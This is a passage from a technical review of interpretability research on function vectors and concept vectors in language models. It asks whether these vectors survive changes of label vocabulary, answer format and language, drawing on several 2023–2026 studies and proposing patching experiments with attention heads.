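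A vector that scores well with the original labels may still not encode the task. The post *the imposters among us function vectors that ace every check* describes vectors from Llama-3.2-3B for the task of moving a given number of months through the calendar. When the prompts contained only a few different months, the vectors were stable and tripled the model's accuracy on prompts without demonstrations. But they made the model name a neighbouring month regardless of the given number. A sentiment vector could similarly rely on a shortcut, such as whether a review contains "not". Testing it with new labels would then measure how well the shortcut transfers.

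The weakness Zheng and colleagues found affects some transfer tests more than others. In a test that goes from positive/negative to cat/dog, the donor prompt uses familiar labels, so its vector can select a task the model already knows, and the recipient prompt supplies the new assignment. The weakness affects vectors extracted from cat/dog demonstrations. These include the comparison vector, which shows how well any vector could do in that recipient. If the comparison vector fails while the positive/negative vector works with its own labels, one likely reason is that the model doesn't compress an arbitrary assignment into one state. It could still judge the review separately and look up the label in the demonstrations.

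## Does a function vector survive a change of answer format, language or symbols?

A familiar relation such as "opposite of" avoids the problem of arbitrary labels, because the model has already learned it and we can prompt for the answer in several forms. The opposite of "hot" might be "cold", the French "froid", or the letter of the correct multiple-choice option. If a function vector encoded only the relation, all three kinds of prompt would produce nearly the same vector.

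*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that function vectors depend on the answer format. Vectors for the same relation differed sharply between formats, and inserting one often made the model answer in the format the vector came from. A second kind of vector, built from other attention heads, changed much less between formats but had a weaker effect.

### One relation in three formats

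The study used seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple → fruit), causes and effects (rain → wet), translation, past tenses and plurals. Each appeared in three formats. Two were open-ended with five demonstrations, one in English and the other in French (or Spanish in some tests). The third had three multiple-choice questions in English. For antonyms, one question gave four options for "unveil", and the answer was "(d)", the letter for "conceal". Each of the 21 combinations of relation and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. The models were Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B).

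Each change of format altered more than the answer words. The French prompts also had French inputs, and the multiple-choice prompts had a list of options, different headings and fewer demonstrations.

### Choosing heads by effect or by similarity

The function vectors came from the heads with the largest average indirect effect, as in Todd's method. Here, though, Opiełka and colleagues averaged each head's causal indirect effect (CIE) over all formats as well as all relations:

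$$\mathrm{AIE}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{d\in\mathcal D}\frac{1}{|\tilde P_d|}\sum_{\tilde p\in\tilde P_d}\mathrm{CIE}(a\mid\tilde p).$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the set of datasets, each of which is one relation in one format, and $\tilde P_d$ is the set of prompts with mismatched demonstrations for dataset $d$.

Their other method, representational similarity analysis, ignores the model's answers. For each head $a$, they recorded the output $v_i$ on every prompt $i$ and computed the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs. They then measured whether pairs with the same relation tended to be more similar:

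$$\mathrm{RSA}(a) = \rho\big(\cos(v_i,v_j),\; C_{ij}\big) \quad\text{over all pairs } i<j.$$

$C_{ij}$ is 1 if the two prompts show the same relation, in any format, and 0 otherwise. $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. A head scores high if its output is similar for English antonyms and multiple-choice antonyms but different for plurals. A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads.

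The two methods picked mostly different heads, although in similar layers. The top five heads didn't overlap in any model, and the top 20 had at most four in common. In Llama 3.1 70B, the top 100 had six in common. Two random sets of 100 from its 5,120 heads would share about two, so the methods aren't completely unrelated.

### How different are the vectors?

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90. Vectors for the same relation from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts had a similarity close to zero. The concept vectors grouped mainly by relation but still reflected the format somewhat, with an average similarity of 0.55 within a question type. This contrast partly results from the method, because the researchers selected the concept heads for being similar across these formats.

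When the multiple-choice prompts asked for the word itself ("flat" instead of "(b)"), their function vectors still grouped apart from the open-ended ones. So the letters aren't the main reason for the difference, and the layout of the question can change a function vector a great deal even when both formats use ordinary words as answers. We therefore can't use the near-orthogonality to measure the effect of a new label vocabulary.

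Opiełka and colleagues infer that function vectors have no shared representation of the relation that linear methods could find. Their similarity figures don't establish this. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a relation part and a format part, $v_{r,F} = a_r + b_F$, with all the parts at right angles. If the relation parts have equal length, and so do the format parts, then two relations in the same format have the similarity

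$$\frac{|b|^2}{|a|^2+|b|^2}.$$

If this is 0.90, the format part accounts for 90% of the squared length and the relation part for 10%. The similarity between one relation's vectors in two formats is then $|a|^2/(|a|^2+|b|^2) = 0.10$. The vectors are nearly orthogonal, although their relation parts are identical. We could look for a shared relation part by subtracting each format's average vector and comparing what remains. Opiełka's similarity analysis did not include this step.

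### The opposite of "salty"

To see what the vectors do, the researchers built prompts with two competing tasks. One prompt shows three English antonym pairs, then two English words with their French translations, and ends with "salty". Llama 3.1 70B mostly continued with the translations, giving a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French word for "salty", and 2% to the antonym "sweet". The researchers then took a vector extracted from antonym prompts, multiplied it by 10 and added it at the last token. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points.

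| Format of the donor prompts | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English words | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| French words | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The function vector from French prompts made the model give antonyms, but in French ("su" and "dou" are probably the starts of "sucré" and "doux"). The one from multiple-choice prompts mainly produced a bracket, as in "(d)". This is slightly odd because the example prompt in the paper already ends with an opening bracket, so the next token should be a letter. We also can't tell from the bracket whether the vector still contained the antonym relation. The prompt about "salty" had no options, so a letter after the bracket would not have referred to anything.

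The French answers may not come from the vector alone, since the recipient prompt also contained French words. Vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French answers almost as much as vectors from French prompts. These vectors seem to encourage translation or the use of a foreign language in general, with the recipient prompt determining which language. The effect was clear in the two large models and negligible in the small ones.

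Across the other relations, function vectors had the largest effects when the formats matched but often lost much of that effect when they didn't, especially if the vectors came from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors had smaller but steadier effects. To measure consistency another way, the researchers compared the model's next-token probabilities after adding an English vector with those after adding a vector from another format. The probabilities differed less for concept vectors in every model. However, a vector with no effect would get a perfect score, so this measure favors weaker vectors. The "salty" example is better evidence of consistency because the concept vectors had large effects in all three cases, but it is only one query.

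### A task has to be in the prompt already

In another test, the recipient prompt mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations and ended with "vivo" (alive). Concept vectors extracted from English antonyms pushed the model towards the Spanish antonym "muerto" (dead). So a vector taken from answers in one vocabulary helped the model answer in another, which is close to the transfer between label vocabularies that we are asking about. However, the effects were smaller than in the original test, and the prompt already contained three Spanish antonym pairs, so the vector only had to push the model towards one of two tasks already demonstrated there.

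Concept vectors barely worked on prompts with only a query. They seem to strengthen a task that the prompt already shows, whereas function vectors can trigger one that it doesn't. This would be a problem in a transfer test with shuffled cat/dog demonstrations, because those don't show the task. The patching results fit this explanation, since they came from prompts with mismatched demonstrations and none of the strongest heads was a concept head.

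A test with competing tasks would suit concept vectors better. The prompt could label three film reviews "cat" or "dog" by sentiment and two more by whether the film is a comedy. We would first choose concept heads that represent sentiment similarly under several label vocabularies. We would then add a concept vector from positive/negative prompts and see whether the model labels by sentiment more often, still using "cat" and "dog".

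### Invariant and equivariant vectors

Opiełka and colleagues describe concept vectors as invariant and function vectors as equivariant. An earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), defines invariance for a representation $f$ of a prompt $x$ as

$$f(t(x)) = f(x)$$

for every change $t$ that preserves the concept's meaning, such as a change of format. Equivariance, in its usual mathematical sense, means that the representation changes in a corresponding way:

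$$f(t(x)) = t'(f(x)).$$

Suppose we replace "positive" and "negative" with "cat" and "dog" throughout a prompt. An invariant vector would stay the same and contain no information about the labels, so the recipient prompt would have to supply the label words and show which class each one stands for. An equivariant vector would change with the labels, so it would work well with the labels it came from and tend to bring them into other prompts, as the French and multiple-choice vectors did.

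The steering results show only that the model's outputs follow the donor's format. For strict equivariance, the change $t'$ would also have to be the same for every relation, so that moving from English to multiple choice altered the antonym vector and the plural vector in the same way. If $t'$ added a fixed vector, we could swap label vocabularies with the kind of arithmetic that Todd and colleagues used for lists.

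### The same heads matter in every format

Patching within one format might favour heads that are specific to that format, so Opiełka and colleagues repeated the search in Llama 3.1 70B with donor and recipient prompts in different formats. They took each head's average output from correct prompts in one format and inserted it into mismatched prompts in another. Each cell below gives the largest average rise in the probability of the right answer that any single head produced. The number in brackets is how many of the five strongest heads were also among the function vector's usual five.

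| Donor format | Into English words | Into French words | Into multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | – | 0.22 (4) | 0.02 (2) |
| French words | 0.41 (4) | – | 0.01 (1) |
| Multiple choice | 0.23 (3) | 0.12 (4) | – |

No concept head was among the strongest five in any of the six combinations. One function-vector head, in layer 31, was there every time.

This is compatible with the near-orthogonal vectors because the same head can contribute to the task in each format while producing a different output in each. Even if the same heads contribute with positive/negative and cat/dog labels, a vector from one pair might not work with the other.

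The entry of 0.23 is harder to reconcile with the "salty" example. Patching in outputs from prompts answered with letters raised the probability of the right English word by up to 23 points, yet the multiple-choice function vector produced a bracket. The strength of the intervention may explain this. Patching replaces one head's output with another of ordinary size, whereas the steering test added the outputs of five heads, multiplied by 10. If most of each vector reflects the format, such a strong addition could overwhelm the format of the recipient prompt. The mismatched prompts also differ in having only English words as answers and no competing task.

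The 0.23 is the study's most encouraging result for label transfer, because the answers changed from letters to words and the recipient's demonstrations supplied only the new format, except that they still listed antonyms as answers, which narrowed down what kind of word to give. A patch from multiple-choice prompts about another relation would show how much of the gain depends on the relation. We also can't say how much the change of format reduced the gain without figures for patches within one format.

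The transfers into multiple choice had almost no effect. Multiple-choice prompts require the model to match its chosen word to a letter, which open-ended prompts don't. A prompt with cat/dog labels requires a similar step, so the direction of transfer could matter. A vector from an unusual answer format may help in an ordinary one, but not the other way around.

### Are concept heads just bystanders?

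Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads might detect the task for the function-vector heads to carry out, or might form a backup that normally makes little difference. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they make so little difference. The researchers had 17 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters continue abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B, with words in place of the letters. They set the outputs of more and more heads to zero, starting with the highest-ranked, and compared the loss with that from removing random heads.

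Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads, with 12.5% of heads removed. For concept heads, the largest extra loss was 20.7 points, with 19.5% removed. So concept heads matter as a group, even though single-head patching didn't identify them. Part of the loss may come from heads that belong to both groups, because 19.5% of the heads in Llama 3.1 70B is about 1,000 heads. The experiment doesn't show what the concept heads contribute, which could be something other than the abstract pattern.

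### Translation into new languages

The French and multiple-choice prompts changed the inputs along with the answers. Translation allows a cleaner test, because the query can stay in English while only the language of the answer changes. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, extracted one function vector each from English-to-French, English-to-German and English-to-Spanish word pairs. They used Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model. They then added each vector to prompts with only an English word, scaled to the size of the hidden state:

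$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\,\|h_\ell\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The strength $\alpha$ sets how large the addition is relative to the state. For 120 English words in ten target languages, they measured how far the first token of the right translation moved up the model's ranking of next tokens:

$$\Delta\text{rank} = \text{rank without } v - \text{rank with } v.$$

The right translations rose in all ten languages, including seven that appeared in none of the donor prompts (Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi). The gains were largest in the middle layers. In Gemma, the Italian "parola" gained 11.2 percentage points as a translation of "password", the Spanish "contraseña" 2.9 and the Russian "пароль" 0.7. The three vectors were built from similar heads. They shared 8 of their top 10 heads in Gemma, 7 in Llama and 6 in Tiny Aya.

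Laiyk and colleagues also removed the vector's direction from the hidden states:

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot u)\,u, \qquad u = \frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

Translations then fell in the ranking, again in languages other than the donor's. Most scores on 11 general benchmarks changed by two points or less, and the largest change was a three-point drop for Gemma on one set of yes/no questions. The direction therefore seems to matter for translation in particular, though all the models are small.

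The correct word can rise in rank without becoming the model's answer. According to the paper, a word that climbs from 10,000th to 5,000th place is still far from being chosen. Languages with other scripts showed the largest gains, but they also started from much lower ranks. A vector that made all Chinese words more likely would also improve the rank of the right one. The examples suggest that the vector does more than this, because the tokens that gained most were often translations of the particular query, such as the Chinese word for "wallet". It would help to know how much the right Chinese word gained compared with other Chinese words.

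These results are good evidence that a translation vector isn't tied to the vocabulary of its demonstrations. This fits the finding that Todd's French vector worked without decoding to readable French. The test doesn't show that the model can be steered into one chosen vocabulary, because the recipient prompt named no target language and translations in several languages became more likely together. A prompt with mismatched English–Hindi pairs would indicate the target language without demonstrating translation, but it still wouldn't test arbitrary labels.

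### Emotion labels across languages

Results on a classification task are mixed. In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extracted function vectors from sentences annotated with emotions such as joy and fear, and used them on sentences in other languages. The language of the sentences changed between donor and recipient, but the emotions to choose from stayed the same, and the recipient prompt listed them.

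On English sentences, Qwen3-8B had a macro-F1 score of 36.4 without a vector and between 50.5 and 54.4 with one, whichever of five languages the vector came from. (Macro-F1 combines missed and wrong labels for each emotion and averages over the emotions, with a maximum of 100.) On German sentences, the score rose from 16.9 to at least 41.3. These vectors worked much better than GPT-J's sentiment vector, probably in part because the researchers spread the intervention over several layers. Intervening on only one or two layers improved the score little.

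The researchers then added irrelevant options, such as colours and nations, to the list of emotions. The score on English sentences dropped to 0.6 without a vector, but was between 45.4 and 50.2 with one. For one sentence expressing fear, the model answered "yellow" without the vector and "fear" with it. Much of this gain must come from choosing emotion words over irrelevant ones, since the model already scored 36.4 when the list contained only emotions. The vector evidently carries information about which kind of label to use. If a prompt used "cat" and "dog" as labels, the same information could make the model more likely to answer "joy" or "fear" instead.

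The vectors from different languages were very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3-8B and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. Xue and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared representation of the task. But Opiełka's function vectors for different relations reached 0.90 when the question type was the same, so a common prompt format could account for much of the similarity. The improved scores are stronger evidence of a shared representation.

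### Numbers and letters

When Shan moved an operation between numbers and letters, the experiment changed the inputs, the answers and the prompt's description of the symbols. The intervention added the difference between the states for "previous" and "next" on the same number, which should cancel much of what depends on the number, the symbol set and the format. This may be why the operation partly transferred, whereas Opiełka's whole function vectors also transferred their format.

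Shan added the difference in layers 20 and 21 of 28, just before the layer where the answer itself began to transfer. This closed 60% of the gap from numbers to letters and 51% from letters to numbers. Four other controls, such as adding zero or replacing a state with itself, had exactly zero effect, so the procedure alone didn't cause the shift.

The prediction held for changing "next" to "previous" in one wording of the prompt, but results for closely related versions were less consistent. The reverse change, from "previous" to "next", passed in the first half of the study but failed in the second after correction for multiple tests (adjusted p = 0.097). The original change in a different wording passed only in the second half. No transfer to or from binary strings passed in both. If the model used one representation of "previous" for every symbol set, we would expect more of these versions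 to succeed, although its errors on the unmodified tasks ruled many of them out. The study also didn't include a matching transfer within a single symbol set, so we can't tell how much of the missing 40–49% is due to the change of symbols.

The same subtraction could be used with labels. We could extract one vector from film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" by sentiment, and another from reviews given the same two labels by length. Their difference should contain less of the old label words than either vector alone. We would then add this difference to a prompt whose demonstrations label reviews "cat" or "dog" by length. The test would be whether the model starts to assign "cat" and "dog" by sentiment.

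## Are finding the label set and choosing the right label done by different parts of the model?

A function vector is a sum of attention-head outputs. If some heads supply the words "positive" and "negative" while others classify a review's sentiment, an experimenter could leave the first group out of the sum. The resulting vector might then work in a prompt with the labels "cat" and "dog". Two studies from 2025 found evidence for this kind of division, though neither tried to build such a vector.

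### Recognising a task and learning one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways in which demonstrations help. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task and applies what it learned in training, which it can do even if the demonstrated labels are wrong. In task learning, it picks up a new mapping from inputs to labels, as it must when the labels are assigned arbitrarily. In GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, task recognition alone gave some accuracy, but larger models and extra demonstrations didn't improve it. Task learning appeared as models grew and kept improving with more demonstrations.

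In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels "positive" and "negative" and found that large models could follow the swap, while small ones kept using the original meanings. The ability to use unrelated labels such as foo/bar also appeared mainly in larger models. Instruction tuning made models better at learning new mappings, but increased their reliance on the labels' ordinary meanings even more.

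Those models are now old, and later results are more complicated. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with swapped labels, so a new label assignment can hurt performance even in models that partly follow it. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that task recognition and task learning compete during training, and that in-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger. Two abilities can compete whether or not they depend on different heads, so finding out whether they do requires looking inside the model.

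### Scoring heads by the label words

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang and colleagues gave every attention head two scores. The scores use the directions that the model stores for its output tokens. With two labels, these directions span a plane, and $P_Y a$ is the part of a head's output $a$ that lies in that plane. If $w_y$ is the direction for label $y$ and $y^*$ is the correct label, the scores are

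$$\mathrm{TR}(a) = \|P_Y a\|, \qquad \mathrm{TL}(a) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y'\neq y^*}\; a\cdot(w_{y^*}-w_{y'})}{\|P_Y a\|}.$$

The TR score measures how much of the output lies along the label words, and the TL score measures how strongly the output favours the correct label over the wrong ones.

Suppose the directions for "positive" and "negative" are at right angles and have length 1, and the review is favourable. A head that adds 3 along each direction has a TR score of about 4.2 and a TL score of 0. A head that adds 2 along "positive" and −1 along "negative" has a TR score of about 2.2 and a TL score of about 1.3.

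The TR score ignores sign, so a head that adds −3 along each direction also has a TR score of 4.2, although it makes both labels less likely. The TL score divides out the size of the effect, so a head that adds only 0.2 and −0.1 has the same TL score as the one that adds 2 and −1. Yang and colleagues therefore had to test what the high-scoring heads do.

They call the two groups task-recognition heads and task-learning heads, but they use "task recognition" more narrowly than Pan does, to mean finding the set of possible labels without matching them to inputs. That is closer to the label vocabulary than to task identity, so "label-set heads" and "choice heads" are clearer names here.

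### What happens without these heads

The main tests used eight demonstrations, seven classification datasets and six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. In Llama 3 8B, the top 3% of label-set heads attended more than other heads to the labels in the demonstrations, while the top-ranked choice heads attended mostly to the query. The choice heads also came earlier, at layer 17 of 32 on average, versus layer 26 for the label-set heads. Tao's exchanges also suggested that the judgement comes before the word.

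Yang and colleagues then disabled each group under several sets of labels. The heads came from prompts with default labels.

| Labels in the demonstrations | Without label-set heads | Without choice heads |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Share of answers within the label set falls from nearly 100% to about 20% | Accuracy falls by about 30%, share within the label set by about 10% |
| Favourable/unfavourable | Accuracy and share within the label set fall sharply in most models | Not tested |
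| Digits such as 0 and 1 | Little effect | Accuracy falls much as with default labels |
| Default, swapped | Accuracy falls close to zero | Accuracy rises |

The default labels give good evidence that a model can lose the ability to choose the right label and still answer with a permitted one. There is weaker evidence that a model can lose the label set and still choose correctly among the labels. Without the label-set heads, only 20% of the answers are labels, so accuracy can't exceed 20%. The model may still usually choose the right label within that 20%, but only a comparison of the labels' probabilities would show this.

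Digit labels are the most relevant case for label transfer. Choice heads identified using labels like "positive" and "negative" still mattered when the labels were 0 and 1. The digits didn't consistently mean "no" and "yes", since 0 stood for "negative" in film reviews but "true" in sentence pairs. So some of the same heads help choose the answer under both vocabularies.

Label-set heads transferred less consistently. In the Llama models, disabling the heads found on film reviews brought accuracy close to zero on two datasets with true/false or true/maybe/false labels, so these heads aren't specific to sentiment words. But disabling them had little effect when the labels were digits. A model may use other heads to pick up digits from the prompt, and we don't know which heads would pick up "cat" and "dog".

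The swapped labels suggest that choice heads don't simply learn the assignment shown in the demonstrations. Yang and colleagues expected accuracy to rise without these heads, because the swap contradicts the mapping they had captured. If so, the heads still promote "positive" for a good review whatever the demonstrations show, which is closer to what Pan calls task recognition than to task learning. They could still help with digit labels if later layers convert their output into a 0 or a 1.

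### A vector of label words can pass the usual test

Yang and colleagues also built function vectors from each group of heads. They averaged the output of each of the top 3% of heads over 50 prompts and summed the averages. They then inserted the sum halfway through the model when the prompt contained only a query. In Llama 3 8B, vectors from label-set heads raised accuracy to roughly what the model reaches with demonstrations. Vectors from choice heads had weaker effects, except in the two Qwen models, where both kinds worked about equally well.

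A vector can make a model classify reviews correctly while mainly supplying the label words, because the model can already judge the reviews. This makes a function vector's success with its original labels harder to interpret. If most of the vector's effect comes from label-set heads, we should expect it to push the model toward "positive" and "negative" even when the prompt's labels are "cat" and "dog".

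Averaging may explain part of the choice heads' weakness. Suppose a choice head adds $d(w_+ - w_-)$ for favourable reviews and the opposite for unfavourable ones, where $w_+$ and $w_-$ are the directions for "positive" and "negative". Over equal numbers of each, the average is

$$\tfrac12\,d(w_+-w_-)+\tfrac12\,d(w_--w_+)=0.$$

A label-set head that adds $c(w_+ + w_-)$ for every review keeps its full output when averaged over reviews, so averaging would preserve the label vocabulary but remove the choice between labels. This loss is partly appropriate, because a task vector must not contain the answer to any particular query. But it also means that a function vector can't hold the property that gives choice heads their high scores.

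The averages evidently keep something else from the choice heads, since they do have an effect in the Qwen models. Vectors from choice heads also did better than vectors from label-set heads when the task was to write a positive or negative film review. In most models, their reviews got higher marks from a language model that gave each review a single rating for sentiment and coherence. This is limited evidence about the task itself, because we can't tell from one rating whether the vector improved the sentiment or the writing.

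### Heads that shift an answer

Yang's scores depend on particular label words, whereas Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, used a task with two explicit steps. They showed Gemma-2 9B sums with answers that were all one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and asked for 3+3. To follow the pattern, the model has to add the numbers and then add one. With 16 demonstrations, it gave the shifted answer 86% of the time.

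Ye and colleagues looked for the heads responsible by running the model on both false and correct sums and swapping activations along individual paths between heads. Some heads act at each demonstrated answer, where they seem to record how it differs from the expected one. Six other heads, called function induction heads, carry the "+1" from those positions to the query. When the outputs of these six were replaced with outputs from correct sums, the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads changed little.

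Each head does only part of the work of adding one. Ye and colleagues added the heads' outputs to a prompt that only repeats numbers ("2=2, 3="). One head made the next number more likely, another made all larger digits more likely, and a third made the original number less likely. Together with three weaker heads, they added one. Ranking heads one by one could therefore easily miss part of the operation.

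They then tested multiple-choice questions with shifted answer letters. If the right option was B, the demonstrations gave C. The model still has to find the correct option, so only the output mapping changes. When they replaced the outputs of the six heads with those from prompts with ordinary letters, the model gave the shifted letter only 12% of the time. With nine heads replaced, it almost never gave the shifted letter and mostly gave the ordinary one. The heads had been identified using arithmetic, so their effect on answer letters is good evidence that the model reuses them.

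The intervention changed the label and left the choice of option largely intact, as we would expect if the two steps are separate. But the donor prompt contained the same question, so the replaced heads might have brought in the ordinary letter itself. For sums, Ye and colleagues got the same result by setting the heads to zero or to an average, which makes this explanation unlikely, but they didn't report those checks for the letters.

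It's less clear that the heads provide a reusable output mapping. Nobody inserted the heads' outputs from arithmetic prompts into multiple-choice prompts to see if the letters would shift. The same heads produce different outputs for different offsets, and one contributes mainly when the offset is two. The model seems to reuse the heads, but with outputs that depend on the prompt.

Labels like "cat" and "dog" also have no order to shift along, so the model has to look up each pairing. Ye and colleagues compare their task with an earlier experiment by Halawi and colleagues, whose demonstrations permute news labels, for example by calling every business story "sci/tech". There too, models formed the ordinary answer in early layers and changed it in late ones, using attention heads that copy the false labels. A cat/dog assignment is more like this permutation than like adding one. Ye and colleagues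 don't claim that one mechanism covers every function, and all their own cases involve shifts.

In Llama 2 7B, none of the function induction heads were among Todd's ten function-vector heads, which were in layers 9 to 16. The function induction heads were in layers 29 to 31. If the model relabels answers this late, a function vector might contain the task without the relabelling, which would help transfer. However, Llama 2 was the weakest of the models examined in detail. It got only 6% of the shifted sums right for numbers up to 9, and its function induction heads came closer to adding two than one. The comparison would be worth repeating in Gemma-2.

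### Do different heads carry different information?

Models can also learn a task from an instruction, which helps test how to interpret the use of separate heads. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They chose heads by their causal effect, as Todd did, but used irrelevant text instead of shuffled demonstrations. In the best models, these vectors raised accuracy on query-only prompts from below 20% to above 50%.

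Most of the top 20 heads differed between instructions and demonstrations. The two lists had 7 heads in common in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. Since the 8B model has 1,024 heads, two random lists of 20 would share about

$$\frac{20\times 20}{1024}\approx 0.4$$

heads, so an overlap of 4 is small but about ten times what chance would give.

Davidson and colleagues then built vectors by combining heads selected using one kind of prompt, demonstrations or instructions, with activations from the other. Vectors made from demonstration activations in the instruction heads mostly lost less accuracy than vectors made from instruction activations in the demonstration heads. So heads outside the demonstration list still contained useful information about the demonstrated task. The 20 strongest heads are those where an intervention has the most effect, but the same information may be present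 elsewhere.

Adding both vectors together usually worked better than adding either one alone. The two may hold complementary information, but in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from the added vector being larger.

The study left out a few classification datasets because short instructions didn't make the expected answer format clear enough, so it provides little evidence about class labels. However, instructions could be good donor prompts for a transfer test. "Decide whether the reviewer liked the film" describes the task without using "positive" or "negative". A vector from this instruction might still bias the model towards "yes", but it would have no demonstrated labels to carry over.

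A single head may also carry more than one kind of information. A label-set head might add $c(w_+ + w_-)$ together with a component that represents film reviews, which Yang's scores would miss because they ignore everything outside the label plane. Removing that head's output from a function vector would then remove some of the task along with the label words. We can't recover the heads' separate contributions from their sum alone, so any separation has to happen before we add them.

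### Is relabelling a second task?

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* tested task vectors in Gemma 3 models on prompts that combine several tasks. The demonstrations applied different operations to different words. The vector from the last token before the answer made the model do the first operation, but its effect faded for the later ones. Vectors for the later operations formed at the commas just before their answers, but inserting those alone didn't fully restore the operations either. When the model had to repeat one task, such as giving three antonyms, a single vector's effect lasted longer.

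Yang and colleagues studied a similar combination, in which the model gives a country's capital and then the antonym of another word. Disabling the choice heads for one operation barely affected the other, but disabling the label-set heads affected both. Across all heads, the label-set scores for the two operations had a rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.30 for the choice scores. The model seems to use many of the same heads to find the possible answers for both operations, and more specialised heads to choose among them.

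Judging a review and relabelling it are more closely linked than the capital and antonym tasks. The capital and the antonym have separate inputs and answers, so the model can prepare the antonym after it has output the capital. Relabelling needs the result of the judgement, and the model outputs only one word, so both steps must be complete by the time it predicts "cat". If the two steps were as separate as the capital and antonym tasks, a vector from a cat/dog prompt might contain only the judgement. Because they aren't, a vector that covers whatever the next word requires could include the relabelling too.

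Ye and colleagues found a separation between layers rather than between positions in the text. A vector taken before the relabelling heads act could leave out their contribution. But taking it from a middle layer doesn't guarantee this, since the state there could already contain information that determines what the later heads do.

In the same study of Gemma 3, a simple classifier could identify the task from the hidden states at nearly every formatting token, even when the tasks shared a vocabulary. But most of those states didn't make the model do the task when inserted into another prompt. Two counting tasks, such as counting the fruits in a list of three words, never produced a good vector even with 32 demonstrations, though the models learned the tasks well. So heads whose outputs distinguish sentiment from other tasks may still be unable to make a model judge sentiment.

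### Moving one group of heads at a time

We could test Yang's two groups of heads directly by replacing the outputs of the label-set heads, the choice heads or both in a recipient prompt with those from a donor prompt. The donor prompt uses positive/negative labels and ends with a favourable review. In the recipient prompt, "cat" means favourable and "dog" means unfavourable. The recipient ends with an unfavourable review, so its normal answer is "dog".

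The table shows what to expect if only the two groups of heads determine the model's label. The choice heads could encode a judgement that applies to any label vocabulary, or only a preference between two particular words.

| Heads moved | Choice heads carry a judgement | Choice heads carry a preference between two words |
|---|---|---|
| None | "dog" | "dog" |
| Choice heads | "cat" | "cat" or "dog", about equally often |
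| Label-set heads | "negative" | "positive" or "negative", about equally often |
| Both | "positive" | "positive" |

The answer "negative" would be especially informative because it would combine the recipient's judgement with the donor's vocabulary, the reverse of what Tao and colleagues produced by moving whole hidden states. A mixture of "cat" and "dog" answers would be harder to interpret, because it could also mean that the move disrupted the choice of label.

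Real models would probably give less clear results. Yang's digit experiment suggests that different heads may supply different vocabularies, so we would have to find the label-set heads for both prompts and replace all their outputs. Otherwise the recipient's heads would keep supplying "cat" and "dog". Later layers could also read the labels from the demonstrations again.

This test moves the state of a single query. To test a function vector, we would instead average the outputs of each group of heads over many positive/negative prompts and add the averages to a recipient prompt with balanced, shuffled cat/dog demonstrations. If the label-set heads bring in the old vocabulary, adding the full function vector should make the model answer "positive" and "negative", and leaving those heads out should reduce these answers more than leaving out the same number of random heads. Fewer old labels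 would not be enough to show that the remaining vector carries the task, because the model would also have to separate favourable from unfavourable reviews using "cat" and "dog", whichever label it assigns to which.
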